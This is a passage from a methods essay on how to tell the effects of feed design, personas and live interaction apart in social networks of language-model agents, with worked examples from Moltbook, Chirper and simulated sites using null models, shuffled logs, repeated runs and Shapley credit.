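The equivalent for a social site is to replace the agents with random accounts and leave the software unchanged. Each account wakes on the same schedule as a real agent and receives the feed that the site would have sent. It picks posts from the feed at random, comments and upvotes with fixed probabilities, and sometimes publishes a post of its own. If the researcher wants to follow topics as well as numbers, the account can publish posts drawn at random from those that solitary agents wrote.

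Random accounts show how much of a pattern can arise when no account responds to what posts say. These accounts still affect one another, since each vote can change what the next account sees, so researchers also need the solitary and recorded-feed conditions to learn what would happen without live peers.

The argument over the rule against losses also applies here, because researchers have to decide what counts as part of the site and what counts as part of the accounts. A person scrolls from the top and may stop after three posts, while an agent receives perhaps 25 posts as one block of text and could answer any of them. If agents favour the first post in the block, the ranking affects them through a habit of the model. Researchers can measure this habit by giving solitary agents the same posts in different orders, then build two sets of random accounts, one with the habit and one without.

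Researchers also have to choose whether random accounts should be equally active. De Marzo and colleagues gave each simulated wiki agent the same number of edits and pages as a real one, so their simulation can explain crowded pages but not why some agents wrote more than others. Researchers should also copy small details of the software, such as how soon a vote changes the ranking and when old posts leave the feed. These details can matter, since LiCalzi and colleagues found that one of them nearly doubled efficiency.

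### Regularities on Moltbook

No published study seems to have run this baseline for Moltbook, but simple calculations suggest what it might show. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia describe the sizes of posts and communities there as heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are vastly larger than the rest. For posts with at least 100 comments, the exponent was 2.22, so the share of posts reaching a given number of comments falls by a factor of about 2.3 each time that number doubles. Communities also differed enormously in their number of posts, even excluding the five that new agents join by default.

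The researchers suggest that agents follow majorities and prefer popular content. Random accounts could probably also produce heavy tails if the feed gave busy posts and communities more exposure. Reproducing the exact exponent would be a harder test. Over the full eight months of data, a lognormal fits comments per post better than a pure power law.

The researchers measured how attention to posts faded by tracking the growth in a post's total comments over 30 minutes, as a fraction of the total so far. This fraction fell roughly as one over the post's age, as on Twitter, with a fitted exponent of −1.23. But a post that received one comment an hour forever would also have an exponent of about −1, because each new comment is a smaller fraction of a growing total. An exponent near −1 is therefore not evidence that attention fades. Better evidence is that the fitted exponent is steeper than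 −1 and that most posts became inactive within hours. Accounts acting at random would also produce some fading, since new posts push old ones down the feed.

Voting is harder to explain. On Reddit, average upvotes grow in proportion to the number of comments. On Moltbook they grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79, so a discussion with a hundred times as many comments has only about 38 times as many upvotes. The simplest random accounts would not reproduce this. If $V$ accounts read a post, and each upvotes with probability $q$ and comments with probability $c$, then

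$$\text{expected upvotes} = qV, \qquad \text{expected comments} = cV.$$

Both grow in proportion to readers, so the exponent is about 1. Making accounts less willing to upvote lowers $q$ but leaves the exponent unchanged. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia tested four other explanations (downvotes, the author's standing, votes that stop before comments do, and contentious subjects), and none accounted for the exponent.

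Repeated comments, which are not among the four, could also explain the exponent of 0.79. Suppose an account can upvote a post once but comment on it many times, and upvotes are proportional to the number of different commenters. Comments per commenter would then have to rise by a factor of 2.6 when a discussion becomes a hundred times larger, for example from 1.2 to 3.2. The researchers' spam filter would not exclude this, since it removes posts only when the average exceeds five comments per commenter. Plotting upvotes against the number of different commenters would test the idea. Reddit has the same voting rule, so this explanation would still leave open why agents return to large discussions more than people do.

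Random accounts might also show low reciprocity. Li's network has 22,620 agents and 68,207 links from commenters to posters. If accounts chose posters uniformly at random, about 0.013% of links would be reciprocated. The observed rate is 1.09%, which is low by human standards but about eighty times the random rate. Some of the excess must come from very active accounts, which are more likely to link to each other by chance, so random accounts with realistic activity levels would be a fairer comparison.

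### Six changes to a simulated network

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) kept the agents and changed the feed. They created 500 agents with GPT-4o-mini and gave each a persona based on a respondent to a US election survey, including age, religion and party. At each step, one agent could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow another agent. The agent saw ten posts, five from agents it followed and five popular ones from agents it didn't. They ran each version five times, for 10,000 steps each time.

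In the original version, about 92% of follow links stayed within one political camp, a pattern the researchers call echo chambers. Attention was very unequal, with Gini coefficients of 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. More partisan agents received slightly more followers and reposts, but the correlations were only 0.11 and 0.09, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in either.

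Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes, four of which altered the five posts from agents that the reader did not follow.

| Change | Most followers | Most reposts | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 243 | |
| Show the newest posts | 56 | 57 | Much less inequality, stronger link between partisanship and attention |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | 121 | Somewhat less inequality |
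| Favour the other party's posts | 188 | 181 | Little change |
| Favour empathetic and reasoned posts | 168 | 180 | Links within a camp fell to 87%, partisanship mattered less, inequality rose slightly |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | 169 | Little change in structure, more following and reposting |
| Hide biographies | 192 | 200 | Little change |

The paper concludes that echo chambers, inequality and the amplification of extreme users can arise without recommendation algorithms. But in the original version, the software filled half of every feed with posts picked for their popularity. When the newest posts replaced these, the Gini coefficient fell to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts.

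The average agent had 6.9 followers and the average post had 1.1 reposts. As a crude baseline, if every follow and repost had gone to a random target, the Gini coefficients would have been about 0.21 for followers and 0.50 for reposts. Roughly half of the inequality above this baseline disappeared when the popular posts were removed. The agents' preferences don't account for all of the remaining half, because even accounts acting at random on the actual site would produce higher coefficients than the baseline, since early posts have longer to collect reposts.

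Showing the newest posts strengthened the correlation between partisanship and attention. The researchers suggest this may be because extreme posts stand out more in a neutral feed. Alternatively, popularity ranking in the original version may give a few agents huge followings largely by luck, which hides the effect of partisanship. Removing that luck would raise the correlation even if partisan agents gained no more followers than before. Comparing the number of extra followers per unit of partisanship in the two versions would distinguish between these explanations.

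### What survives a change of feed

Inequality that persists under a new feed doesn't necessarily come from the agents, because all seven versions kept following, reposting and the five posts from followed agents. An agent that gains a few followers early on appears in more feeds and gets more reposts, which show its posts to agents that don't yet follow it. Accounts that acted at random could keep this loop going. Larooij and Törnberg suspect that the connection between reposting and network growth is responsible. Testing this would require versions without reposting, and versions in which the software assigns follow links at random and never changes them.

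Accounts that choose at random would not form echo chambers, because with two equal camps about half of their links would cross between them. For 92% of links to stay within a camp, agents must choose by politics, though the feed may then reinforce their choices. But they don't need to interact to do this, since their personas gave them a party and a solitary agent might pick the same accounts from a list of saved posts. Hiding biographies made little difference, perhaps because the posts revealed the author's politics anyway.

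### Posts that follow the site's suggestions

Moltbook's skill.md file included ideas for posts, such as something the agent had helped its human with that day. Li searched 226,938 posts for three such themes (life as an AI, helping one's human, and asking for advice on a tricky problem) and found them in 2.46%.

| | Posts that matched a suggestion | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Average upvotes | 38.2 | 7.7 |
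| Average comments | 23.5 | 16.9 |
| Naturalness, out of 5 | 4.71 | 3.53 |
| Promotional | 16.6% | 52.5% |

Li calls the other posts "organic" and concludes that the site's suggestions shape the quality of content. The comparison can't show this, because a post can match a suggestion without being caused by it. Audience framing alone may lead a model to write about life as an AI. The site can also influence posts that don't match. "My human" appeared in 17.2% of posts before the security breach, while only 0.33% of Li's sample matched the theme of helping one's human. The files may have spread the phrase well beyond the kind of post they suggested, or agents may have used it without them.

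Promotion explains only part of the gap in upvotes. Even if promotional posts had received no upvotes, the remaining posts would have averaged about 46 in the first group and 16 in the second. Timing might explain more of the gap, if agents followed the suggestions mostly in the early days, when each post had a larger audience. The naturalness scores also look unreliable. Li reports averages of at least 4.15 for each of three periods, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.53 for nearly all posts. To measure a suggestion's effect, a researcher has to remove it for some groups of agents, as Vaid did with the sentence that raised cheating.

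### An experiment on the platform

A full experiment would run the same agents on twelve versions of a site, one for each combination of three settings.

| Setting | Versions |
|---|---|
| Order of the feed | Random, newest first, most upvoted first |
| Vote and follower counts | Shown, hidden |
| Suggestions in the site's files | Present, replaced by neutral text of the same length |

All three feeds should draw the same number of posts from the same pool, such as the last day's posts. Without a shared pool, the random feed would also contain older posts. Agents read the site through data files, so the counts have to be removed from those files as well as the web page. Even then, a feed sorted by upvotes reveals which posts are popular. Schedules and rate limits should stay the same throughout.

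The posting examples need the same care as the suggestions. If every example posts to the community called general, many agents will post there in all twelve versions, and they will seem to prefer busy communities. Using a different community in the examples for each run would show how many agents are following the example.

With ten runs of each version, there are 120 runs. Half show counts and half hide them, so the effect of counts is estimated by comparing 60 runs with 60. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error for that effect is about 3.6 points. Comparing two feeds uses 40 runs of each and has a margin of 4.4 points. Testing whether counts matter more in a popularity feed than in a random one has a margin of nearly 9 points, because it compares two differences, each between two groups of 20 runs.

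Random accounts don't need a language model, so they can then run on the same twelve versions with very little computing power. If switching from popularity order to random order makes upvotes much more equal among agents, and has an equally large effect among random accounts, ranking would be enough to explain that inequality. If agents still concentrate their votes on a few posts when the order is random and the counts are hidden, something in the posts attracts them. Solitary agents that rate the same posts can show whether the model would have favoured those few without any interaction. Ranking and the model's preferences may also strengthen each other, in which case the inequality can't be cleanly separated into a part caused by each.

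## Chance, shuffled data and repeated runs

Many researchers who study Moltbook can't rerun its agents or change the site, and have only a log of who posted what, and when. They can't tell from the log what the agents would have written alone, but it can help them judge whether a pattern is stronger than chance would produce. The result depends on how they define chance, because a pattern may be far stronger than expected under one definition and no stronger than expected under another.

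### Four ways to shuffle a log

To use a null model, researchers measure a pattern in the real data, randomise the data many times, and measure it again in each copy. If 4 of 999 copies score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. A low p-value means that this kind of randomisation would rarely produce the pattern.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys |
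|---|---|---|
| Random graph | The number of accounts and links | Who is active, who is popular, and who is linked to whom |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | How many links each account sends and receives | Which accounts are linked |
| Shuffled identities | What happened at each moment | Which account did it |
| Shifted timings | Each account's own sequence of actions | Which accounts act at the same time |

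Rewiring swaps the targets of two links at a time. If A comments on B and C comments on D, the program changes this to A on D and C on B, and repeats such swaps thousands of times. Every account keeps the same number of links but ends up with different partners.

The result can depend on how the data are shuffled. Suppose two accounts nearly always post within the same ten minutes. If the researcher shifts one account's timeline by a random number of minutes, the overlap disappears from the shuffled data, so the pair looks coordinated. But if both accounts wake at the same minute of every hour, shifting the timeline by whole hours would preserve the overlap, and a shared schedule would be enough to explain it.

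When a pattern exceeds a null model, something the model destroyed must have contributed to it. That may be interaction, a common owner, similar prompts or the feed. None of the four models removes live peers, so none measures the interaction effect.

### Reciprocity on Moltbook

Reciprocity in Li's comment network was 1.09%, which is low by human standards but far above the random rate. In 371 pairs of accounts, each account had commented on a post by the other. Each pair contains two links, so 742 of the 68,207 links were reciprocated.

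With 22,620 accounts there are 22,620 × 22,619 possible links, so the density is

$$d = \frac{68{,}207}{22{,}620 \times 22{,}619} \approx 0.000133.$$

In a random graph, the chance that a link is reciprocated is also $d$. That would give about 4.5 reciprocal pairs, and the observed 371 is 82 times as many. Li puts reciprocity in typical human social networks at 20–30%, roughly 23 times the Moltbook rate.

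The random graph is a weak standard, though, because it makes all accounts equally active. Let account $i$ send $a_i$ links and receive $b_i$, and let $m$ be the total number of links. After degree-preserving rewiring, a link from $i$ to $j$ exists with probability of about $a_i b_j/m$, so the expected number of reciprocal pairs is about

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{m}\right)^2.$$

If every account sent and received three links, the formula would again give about 4.5 pairs. If instead 5% of the accounts sent two thirds of all links and also received two thirds, it would give about 370, almost exactly what Li observed, even if no account returned a comment on purpose. The chance figure for Moltbook is probably lower than 370. *Let There Be Claws* found that the accounts that commented most widely were largely separate from those that attracted the most attention, which keeps the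 products $a_i b_i$ small. Moltbook's reciprocity may well exceed this chance figure too, but probably by much less than a factor of 82.

Missing data affect the comparisons with chance and with human networks differently. Li's collection contains 11.6% of the comments posted in the period. If a collection caught 11.6% of all links at random, each link it caught would have only an 11.6% chance of appearing with its partner, so a true reciprocity of 9.4% would appear as 1.09%. Density would shrink by the same factor, so the ratio of reciprocity to density would still be 82. Li gathered whole threads, not random links, so 9.4% is only an illustration, but the gap between Moltbook and human networks is less certain than it looks. *Let There Be Claws* also found a reciprocity of about 1%, but its crawl was limited to 100 comments per post, so it is missing links too.

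Measured reciprocity also depends on how a link is defined. If A comments on B's post and the two then exchange ten replies underneath, Li's network has one link, from A to B. The opposite link requires B to comment on one of A's posts. In the *Let There Be Claws* data, only 4,032 of 15,083 accounts both posted and commented, so the rest could not be part of a reciprocal pair. For comparison, agents in a simulated world with private messages returned 82% of their messaging ties, according to *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*.

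### Moltbook's network after rewiring

Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, applied degree-preserving rewiring to 17,417 accounts and 161,320 links collected on 2 February. They counted a reply to a comment as a link to the commenter, so their network includes exchanges that Li's leaves out.

| Feature | Moltbook compared with the rewired networks |
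|---|---|
| Clustering (how often two partners of one account are linked to each other) | Higher |
| Modularity (how cleanly the network divides into communities) | Higher |
| Tendency of busy accounts to link to quiet ones | Stronger |
| Inequality in the size of communities | Lower |
| Share of accounts in the largest connected part | About the same |
| Groups of three accounts that include a mutual link | Rarer |

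The higher clustering and modularity mean that activity levels alone don't explain who was linked to whom, but they don't show that agents preferred certain partners. Suppose one set of agents is active in the morning and another in the evening, and each agent comments on random posts from the last hour. The network will divide into two communities even though no agent prefers any partner, and rewiring will mix them. Researchers could allow for this by swapping only links made in the same hour and the same part of the site.

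Timing could also help explain a shortage of mutual links. *Let There Be Claws* reports that the median account was visibly active for 2.48 minutes. An account that stops after a few minutes can't return a comment that arrives an hour later. Rewiring doesn't account for this, so it may predict too many mutual links.

Hou and Ji found that nearly every kind of connected triad (a group of three linked accounts), including closed triangles, was rarer than in the rewired networks, although clustering was higher. This is also odd because rewiring keeps the number of links, so if some kinds of connected triad are rarer, others should be more common. They counted triads in a random sample of 5,000 accounts. If that sample missed a few very busy accounts, it would contain fewer links, and so fewer connected triads of almost every kind. The clustering and modularity results are more dependable.

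### Influence or like choosing like

Even a null model that got activity and timing right would not separate influence from *homophily*, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with the parental question, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian might jump after his friend Joey because Joey inspired him. But the two might also have become friends because they both like rollercoasters, and people who like rollercoasters may be more willing to jump off bridges. Homophily is *latent* when the trait that produced the tie is missing from the data.

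For agents, the hidden trait could be a persona file. In an example with invented numbers, half the agents have a persona with an interest in Stoicism. Those agents post about it in 40% of weeks, and the others do so in 5%. Agents follow others in their own half 90% of the time, and no agent influences another.

If the followed account posted about Stoicism last week, it probably has the persona (89%), so its follower probably has it too (81%), and the follower has a 33% chance of posting about Stoicism this week. If the followed account did not post about Stoicism, the same calculation gives 19%. Followers are therefore 1.7 times as likely to post about Stoicism if the account they follow did so the week before. The posts appear in the order that copying would produce, although no account copied another.

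Adding more of the log to the analysis doesn't generally solve this, because one week of the follower's earlier posts is a noisy sign of its persona. Shalizi and Thomas show that the problem remains after controlling for past behaviour, even if all the relationships are linear. Without strong assumptions, no statistical method can separate influence from latent homophily in such data.

Shalizi and Thomas also examine an argument from one-sided friendships, which other researchers had used to claim that obesity spreads between friends. According to this argument, if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared trait should have the same effect in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas ran 5,000 simulations of 400 people with a hidden trait and no influence, and the expected asymmetry still appeared in about 77% of them. The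 estimated influence was negative in 4,010 of the simulations, so a hidden trait can also make influence look weaker than it is.

Copying can also make a fixed trait seem to influence a choice when it doesn't. In another of their simulations, people first choose by tossing a coin, then keep copying their neighbours, who mostly share the trait with them. After a few hundred steps, the trait predicts the choice. If agents on one model mostly read posts by agents on the same model, a behaviour that spreads by copying could look like a tendency of the model. Someone reading a log can therefore overestimate the effect of the model prior as well as underestimate it.

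The best solution Shalizi and Thomas offer is to measure the hidden trait, or at least the part that affects either the ties or the behaviour. They consider this nearly utopian for people. It is more realistic for agents, because a researcher who runs them can save the model version, the persona file and the memory, but on Moltbook the agents' files are on other people's computers.

Shalizi and Thomas also suggest repeatedly dividing the accounts into two random halves, ignoring who is linked to whom, and testing whether one half's past behaviour helps predict the other half's. Ignoring the links avoids selecting pairs for their similarity. However, the test may have little statistical power, and it fails if one account's hidden trait affects another account other than through observed behaviour.

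### A year of following on Chirper

*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* tried to separate homophily from influence among 32,000 agents on Chirper. Its data cover about seven million posts from April 2023 to May 2024. The researchers represented each post as a vector that encodes its meaning, and each agent as the average of its posts' vectors.

The homophily test used pairs at the moment one agent followed the other, before the tie could have had any effect. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow similar accounts, which is good evidence that similarity came first. It doesn't show that the agents preferred similar accounts, because Chirper lets agents search posts by keyword, and an agent that searches for cats will mostly find accounts that post about cats.

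To test for influence, the researchers followed connected pairs of agents over time and found that their similarity rose about sixfold in a year. To check whether the creators' descriptions of the agents were responsible, they separately examined 4,805 agents without descriptions and found a similar rise. They fairly describe the result as consistent with social influence, but it is also consistent with other explanations.

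An agent without a description still has a model and a growing memory of its own posts. If its early posts lead it to keep writing about conspiracy theories, it may follow other accounts with that interest and then become more like them only because both keep posting about the subject. Pairs that are still connected after a year may be unusual, since agents can unfollow accounts and some stop posting. And if all agents on the site drifted towards the same few subjects, connected pairs would grow more alike along with everyone else. Comparing connected pairs with unconnected pairs that were equally similar at the start would at least remove the general drift.

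Averaging can raise similarity too. Suppose any two posts on the site have a similarity of $c$, whoever wrote them. The similarity between the averages of $N$ posts from each of two agents is then

$$\frac{cN}{1+(N-1)c}.$$

With $c = 0.1$, this is 0.1 for single posts and 0.61 for averages of 14 posts, also a sixfold rise, even though nobody's writing has changed. Chirper's agents wrote about 220 posts each, so the early averages may already have included enough posts to make this effect small. Using the same number of posts for every month would remove it.

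The study also found that agents' posts became less like their descriptions over time, and attributed this to being among other agents. But Zheng and colleagues' copies changed their questionnaire answers a good deal after writing only to themselves, so drift from a starting point isn't necessarily social.

### Feedback and contact on Moltbook

Li, Li and Zhou reached the opposite conclusion about Moltbook. Neither feedback nor contact with other agents seemed to change what an agent posted afterwards, which they call "interaction without influence".

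A negative result like this is somewhat harder to dismiss than Chirper's positive one, because hidden similarity often makes accounts look as if they influence each other, and here there was little apparent influence. But Shalizi and Thomas's simulation shows that hidden similarity can also make influence look weaker than it is. The measure is also fairly coarse, and would barely change if an agent picked up a phrase from another agent and used it in posts about its usual subjects. Influence may also need time, and the study appeared about three weeks after Moltbook opened, while the Chirper data cover a year.

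Li and colleagues also measured how quickly words and phrases came and went. A phrase was "born" on the first day it appeared and "died" the day after its last appearance. Births were very common at first and then levelled off, while deaths rose and then stayed within a band. They conclude that the vocabulary keeps turning over.

A researcher can check how much of this to expect even if the agents' language hadn't changed by keeping all the posts but assigning their dates at random. In the shuffled data, every phrase is still new on the first day, so the birth rate starts at 100% and falls. Deaths still rise towards the end, because any phrase that doesn't reappear in the few remaining days counts as dead. The early burst of births and some of the rise in deaths therefore come from the definitions, and only the difference from the shuffled curves is evidence of how the agents' language changed.

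### A group that predicts more than its members

The tests so far detect similarity between accounts, but agents can also coordinate by doing different things. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests for this with a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent learns only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents can't communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many others are playing.

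Ten identical agents usually fail to make their guesses add up to a target. If the target is 173, the total is 170 when they all guess 17 and 180 when they all guess 18, and they can alternate between the two forever. To succeed, they have to guess differently, for example with seven guessing 17 and three guessing 18.

Riedl's main formula asks whether the group's state predicts its own future better than the members do separately:

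$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).$$

Here $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ is how far agent $k$'s guess was from an equal share of the target. Mutual information, $I$, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A positive $S$ is a sign of *synergy*, information that the agents' guesses contain only when taken together.

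In a simple example, two players each choose heads or tails at random, except that they either match in every round or differ in every round. Knowing whether they match in one round tells you whether they will match in the next, which is one bit of information. Knowing only one player's choice tells you nothing about this, so $S = 1 - 0 - 0 = 1$. If ten agents always act alike, and each agent's choice fully predicts the group's next state, then $S = 1 - 10 = -9$. A negative score can therefore mean that the members duplicate one another, and it doesn't rule out synergy.

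Riedl compared the scores with those from two kinds of shuffled data. One shuffle exchanges guesses among agents within each round. Each round's total stays the same, but no agent keeps a consistent role, so a drop in the score suggests that lasting roles mattered. The other shuffle disrupts timing, and Riedl describes it in two ways. The main text describes shifts that keep each agent's own sequence but break its alignment with the others, while the appendix describes cutting the game into blocks of two rounds and reordering the blocks for all agents together. Reordering the blocks leaves the agents aligned within each one, so it is more a test of whether longer sequences matter than of whether agents adjust to one another.

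Each of three conditions had 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. In the first, agents received only the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the second, they also had personas, and in the third, they had personas plus an instruction to think about what the others might guess. The share of groups that found the target did not differ significantly between conditions.

For $S$, tests that pooled all groups found synergy in every condition. But only about 3.5% of the groups were individually significant at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. A second measure quantifies how well two agents' guesses jointly predict their next guesses, beyond what either predicts alone. It gave clearer results for single groups, but those results depended on the null model.

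| | Rules only | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| p-value after removing time trends | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| p-value after removing what simulated independent guessers would do | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

The two rows of p-values use the same measure, except that they sort the guesses into three levels instead of two. Synergy remains only in the first two conditions after removing time trends, and only in the third after removing the behaviour of simulated agents that mechanically guess the midpoint. Riedl considers the second comparison stricter and concludes that only agents told to think about others truly complemented one another. That may be right, but a p-value of 0.025 is weak support when three conditions are tested, and the same condition shows no sign of synergy once time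 trends are removed.

Synergy doesn't prove that agents communicated, since these agents could affect one another only through the shared message "too high" or "too low". Riedl also points out that very simple systems can have synergy, so it isn't evidence of sophisticated thought. Lasting roles don't have to develop during the game, either. A cautious persona may guess low from the first round, and shuffling identities would destroy that role as well as any that the agents had worked out between them. To measure what mutual adjustment adds, a researcher could give agents the feedback saved from another group's game, so that their guesses no longer affected the messages they received.

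### The same world ten times

Repeating a run can show what else might have happened, whereas shuffling only rearranges the data from a single run. If a joke religion appeared in all ten runs of a site, researchers could be 95% confident that its chance of appearing in any given run was at least 74%. If it appeared in none, the chance could still be as high as 26%.

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* reports ten runs of a fifty-agent simulation, totalling 700 hours. The agents had fixed personas, wrote their own memories, and had no task. They could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group chats. All ten runs started with empty memories and used the same personas, platforms, schedules and copy of a Qwen model. They differed only in the model's random word choices and the resulting timing.

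In every run, the agents contacted many others at first and then concentrated on a few. The researchers called a pair "sustained" if the two agents were in contact for at least seven hours in a row, and counted reading each other's posts as contact. Of the 1,225 possible pairs, about 81 became sustained in an average run, and some pairs did so repeatedly across runs.

The researchers used two chance models to test whether this was more than luck. In the simpler one, every pair has the same 6.6% chance of becoming sustained in each run. The other, degree-preserving rewiring, keeps each agent's number of sustained partners and randomises who they are. The second model matters because two very sociable agents will often become sustained partners even if they have no particular interest in each other.

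| Runs in which the pair was sustained | Pairs observed | Expected with equal chances | Expected after rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 174 | 167.9 | 188.8 |
| At least 3 | 56 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| At least 4 | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| At least 5 | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| At least 6 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

Twenty-three pairs recurred in at least four runs. That is nearly seven times as many as the equal-chance model predicts but only 1.9 times as many as rewiring predicts, so sociability alone would account for about half of them. The remaining excess is statistically reliable (p < 0.0025). It held when the researchers changed the definition of a sustained pair to between five and ten hours, but not when they changed it to four hours.

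The excess appeared only in this reference configuration. Three other collections of personas, with five runs each, showed none, but five runs are too few to rule one out, since random sets of five from the original ten usually showed no excess either. Ten runs with another model, Llama 4 Scout, are more informative. No pair recurred in four or more of them, whereas the expected number under rewiring is 1.9. With an excess as large as the original one, the expected number would be about 3.7, and the chance of seeing no such pairs would be about 2%.

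The study also reports that 32 of 37 measures of the network and the agents' behaviour were stable across the ten runs. Its criterion is lenient, because a measure with an average of 10 could have a standard deviation of 7 and still count as stable. But for the 31 measures the study plots, the median standard deviation was only 17% of the average.

### Recurring pairs and fixed personas

If the same two agents pair up in run after run, chance events in a single run don't explain it. But the ten runs differed only by chance, so anything fixed at the start, including the personas, could have brought the pair together. For example, if one persona is a nurse with a sick parent and another gives advice to carers, the two may find each other every time. Rewiring controls for how sociable each agent is, but not for how well two personas fit.

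The researchers looked for such a fit. Similar personalities did not predict which pairs would last, and similar persona texts did so only weakly. This makes a simple attraction between similar agents unlikely, but the nurse and the adviser could have quite different personas. Pairs whose first exchange was emotionally alike and unusually intense lasted at 1.24 times the average rate. However, the tone of the first exchange added almost nothing to predictions that already accounted for how much the two agents had talked during it.

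The study's memory swap provides some evidence that shared history also matters. Leonard, one of the two agents in the swap, had a regular partner, Mary, who sent his account 574 messages when nothing was changed. After the swap, she sent that account none and sent 30 to the account that now held Leonard's memory. In this one case, her choice followed their shared history rather than the persona.

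To measure how much the personas contribute, researchers could show each agent, alone, the first posts of the other 49 and ask which accounts it would write to. If the agents choose the same partners as in the live runs, the preference existed before any interaction. Researchers could also keep a random selection of the recurring pairs from meeting during the first day. Pairs that form anyway probably depend on the personas or something else fixed at the start, while pairs that no longer form needed that early contact.

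## Dividing credit when causes reinforce each other

Two agents may become regular partners only if their personas fit and they meet early. Removing either condition would then prevent the partnership, so a researcher who removes one cause at a time would credit each with the whole result. The same problem can arise for site-wide patterns.

### A slogan with two causes

Suppose a slogan is common on a site where agents have live peers and the feed lists the most upvoted posts first. To find out why, a researcher runs the site with and without each feature. Agents without live peers read posts that other agents wrote alone, and any ranking uses votes those agents also cast alone. The figures are invented and show the share of posts that contain the slogan.

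| | Random order | Most upvoted first |
|---|---|---|
| No live peers | 5% | 8% |
| Live peers | 15% | 40% |

The two features together raise the share by 35 points. Removing live peers from the full site lowers it by 32 points, and removing the ranking lowers it by 25. These drops add up to 57 points, more than the combined effect of 35. When each feature is added alone to a site with neither, live peers raise the share by only 10 points and the ranking by 3, for a total of 13.

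The missing part is the *joint effect*, the rise that occurs only when both features are present:

$$40 - 15 - 8 + 5 = 22 \text{ points}.$$

Live peers and feed ranking can reinforce each other's effect on the spread of a slogan. Statisticians call this an interaction, but that term would be confusing here. The reinforcement could arise because agents repeat the slogan when they see it at the top of the feed, and other agents upvote the repeats, which keeps it there. This loop needs both live peers to repeat the slogan and ranking to keep it at the top.

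Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation among the players in a game, and researchers also use it to divide credit among causes. Each cause's credit is the average of what it adds across every order in which the causes could arrive.

| Order | Live peers add | Ranking adds |
|---|---|---|
| Live peers first | 10 | 25 |
| Ranking first | 32 | 3 |
| Average | 21 | 14 |

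The averages sum to 35, as they should, but the rule gave each cause half of the 22-point joint effect. The data don't support an equal split over any other, because all 22 points disappear if either cause is absent. A rule that divided all 35 points in proportion to the separate effects of 10 and 3 would give about 27 to live peers and 8 to ranking. Both rules fit the same four figures, and there is no further experiment that would settle the choice between them.

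Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four requirements: the shares add up to the total, causes that always make the same difference get equal shares, a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing, and a cause's share for the sum of two outcomes is the sum of its shares for each. These are reasonable requirements for a fair division, but they aren't facts about agents. The split also depends on the scale. Live peers get 60% of the credit when the researcher uses percentage points and 65% with ratios.

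For most practical questions, one of the original comparisons is more useful than the Shapley figure. If the owner of the full site wants to know what switching off the ranking would do, they need the 25-point figure, because the peers will still be there. The Shapley figure of 14 is the average of 3 and 25, so it would suit someone who thinks a site is as likely to have live peers as not.

The joint effect is hard to measure precisely because it is a difference between two differences. With ten runs per condition and a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, its 95% interval is about 10 to 34 points.

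### Prior knowledge and social context

Ferrarotti and colleagues argue that researchers have to study a model's prior knowledge and its social context together. They draw on an old dispute in psychology over whether behaviour depends more on a person's character or situation. For an agent, the "person" is what the model learned in training, and the "situation" includes the prompt, the conversation so far and the other agents. An agent uses what it learned to respond to its situation, so they conclude that neither alone can explain group behaviour.

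In the naming game, Flint and colleagues' Qwen groups settled on "her" and their GPT-4o groups on "his". Suppose, in round figures, that single agents of both models choose "her" half the time, large Qwen groups always settle on it, and large GPT-4o groups never do. Live peers then raise the share of "her" by 50 percentage points for Qwen and lower it by 50 for GPT-4o, so their average effect is zero. Shapley's rule would attribute the whole difference between a lone GPT-4o agent and a large Qwen group to the model and none of it to live peers, even though both models would have stayed at 50% without live peers.

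This is a strong argument against additive accounting, such as reporting that 70% of a religion came from training and 30% from interaction, but not against baselines. Without the single-agent test, "her" and "his" would look like ordinary preferences of the two models, and nobody would know that the preference appears only in groups. Ferrarotti and colleagues themselves call for tests that separate the situation's contribution from the person's. They also point out that agents suit such experiments better than people do, because researchers can change a prompt and replay an interaction.

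Their argument limits what a baseline can be. No condition isolates the model prior, since even an agent on an empty site has instructions and some idea of where it is. The 5% in the slogan example is the model's rate in that particular situation. A researcher can still validly compare two situations, but can't remove the influence of the situation altogether.

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, are more sceptical. They imagine rebuilding the Bass model, a classic account of how new products spread, with language-model agents. In the simple version, each year an agent adopts the product because of advertising with probability $p$, or because of its neighbours with probability $q$ times the share of them that have adopted it. A researcher can change $p$ or $q$ and see how the adoption curve changes. Once the agents talk to each other, the researcher has thousands of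 pages of conversation and can change only prompts, personas and memory. Zeng and colleagues conclude that "causal variables cannot be easily identified or isolated".

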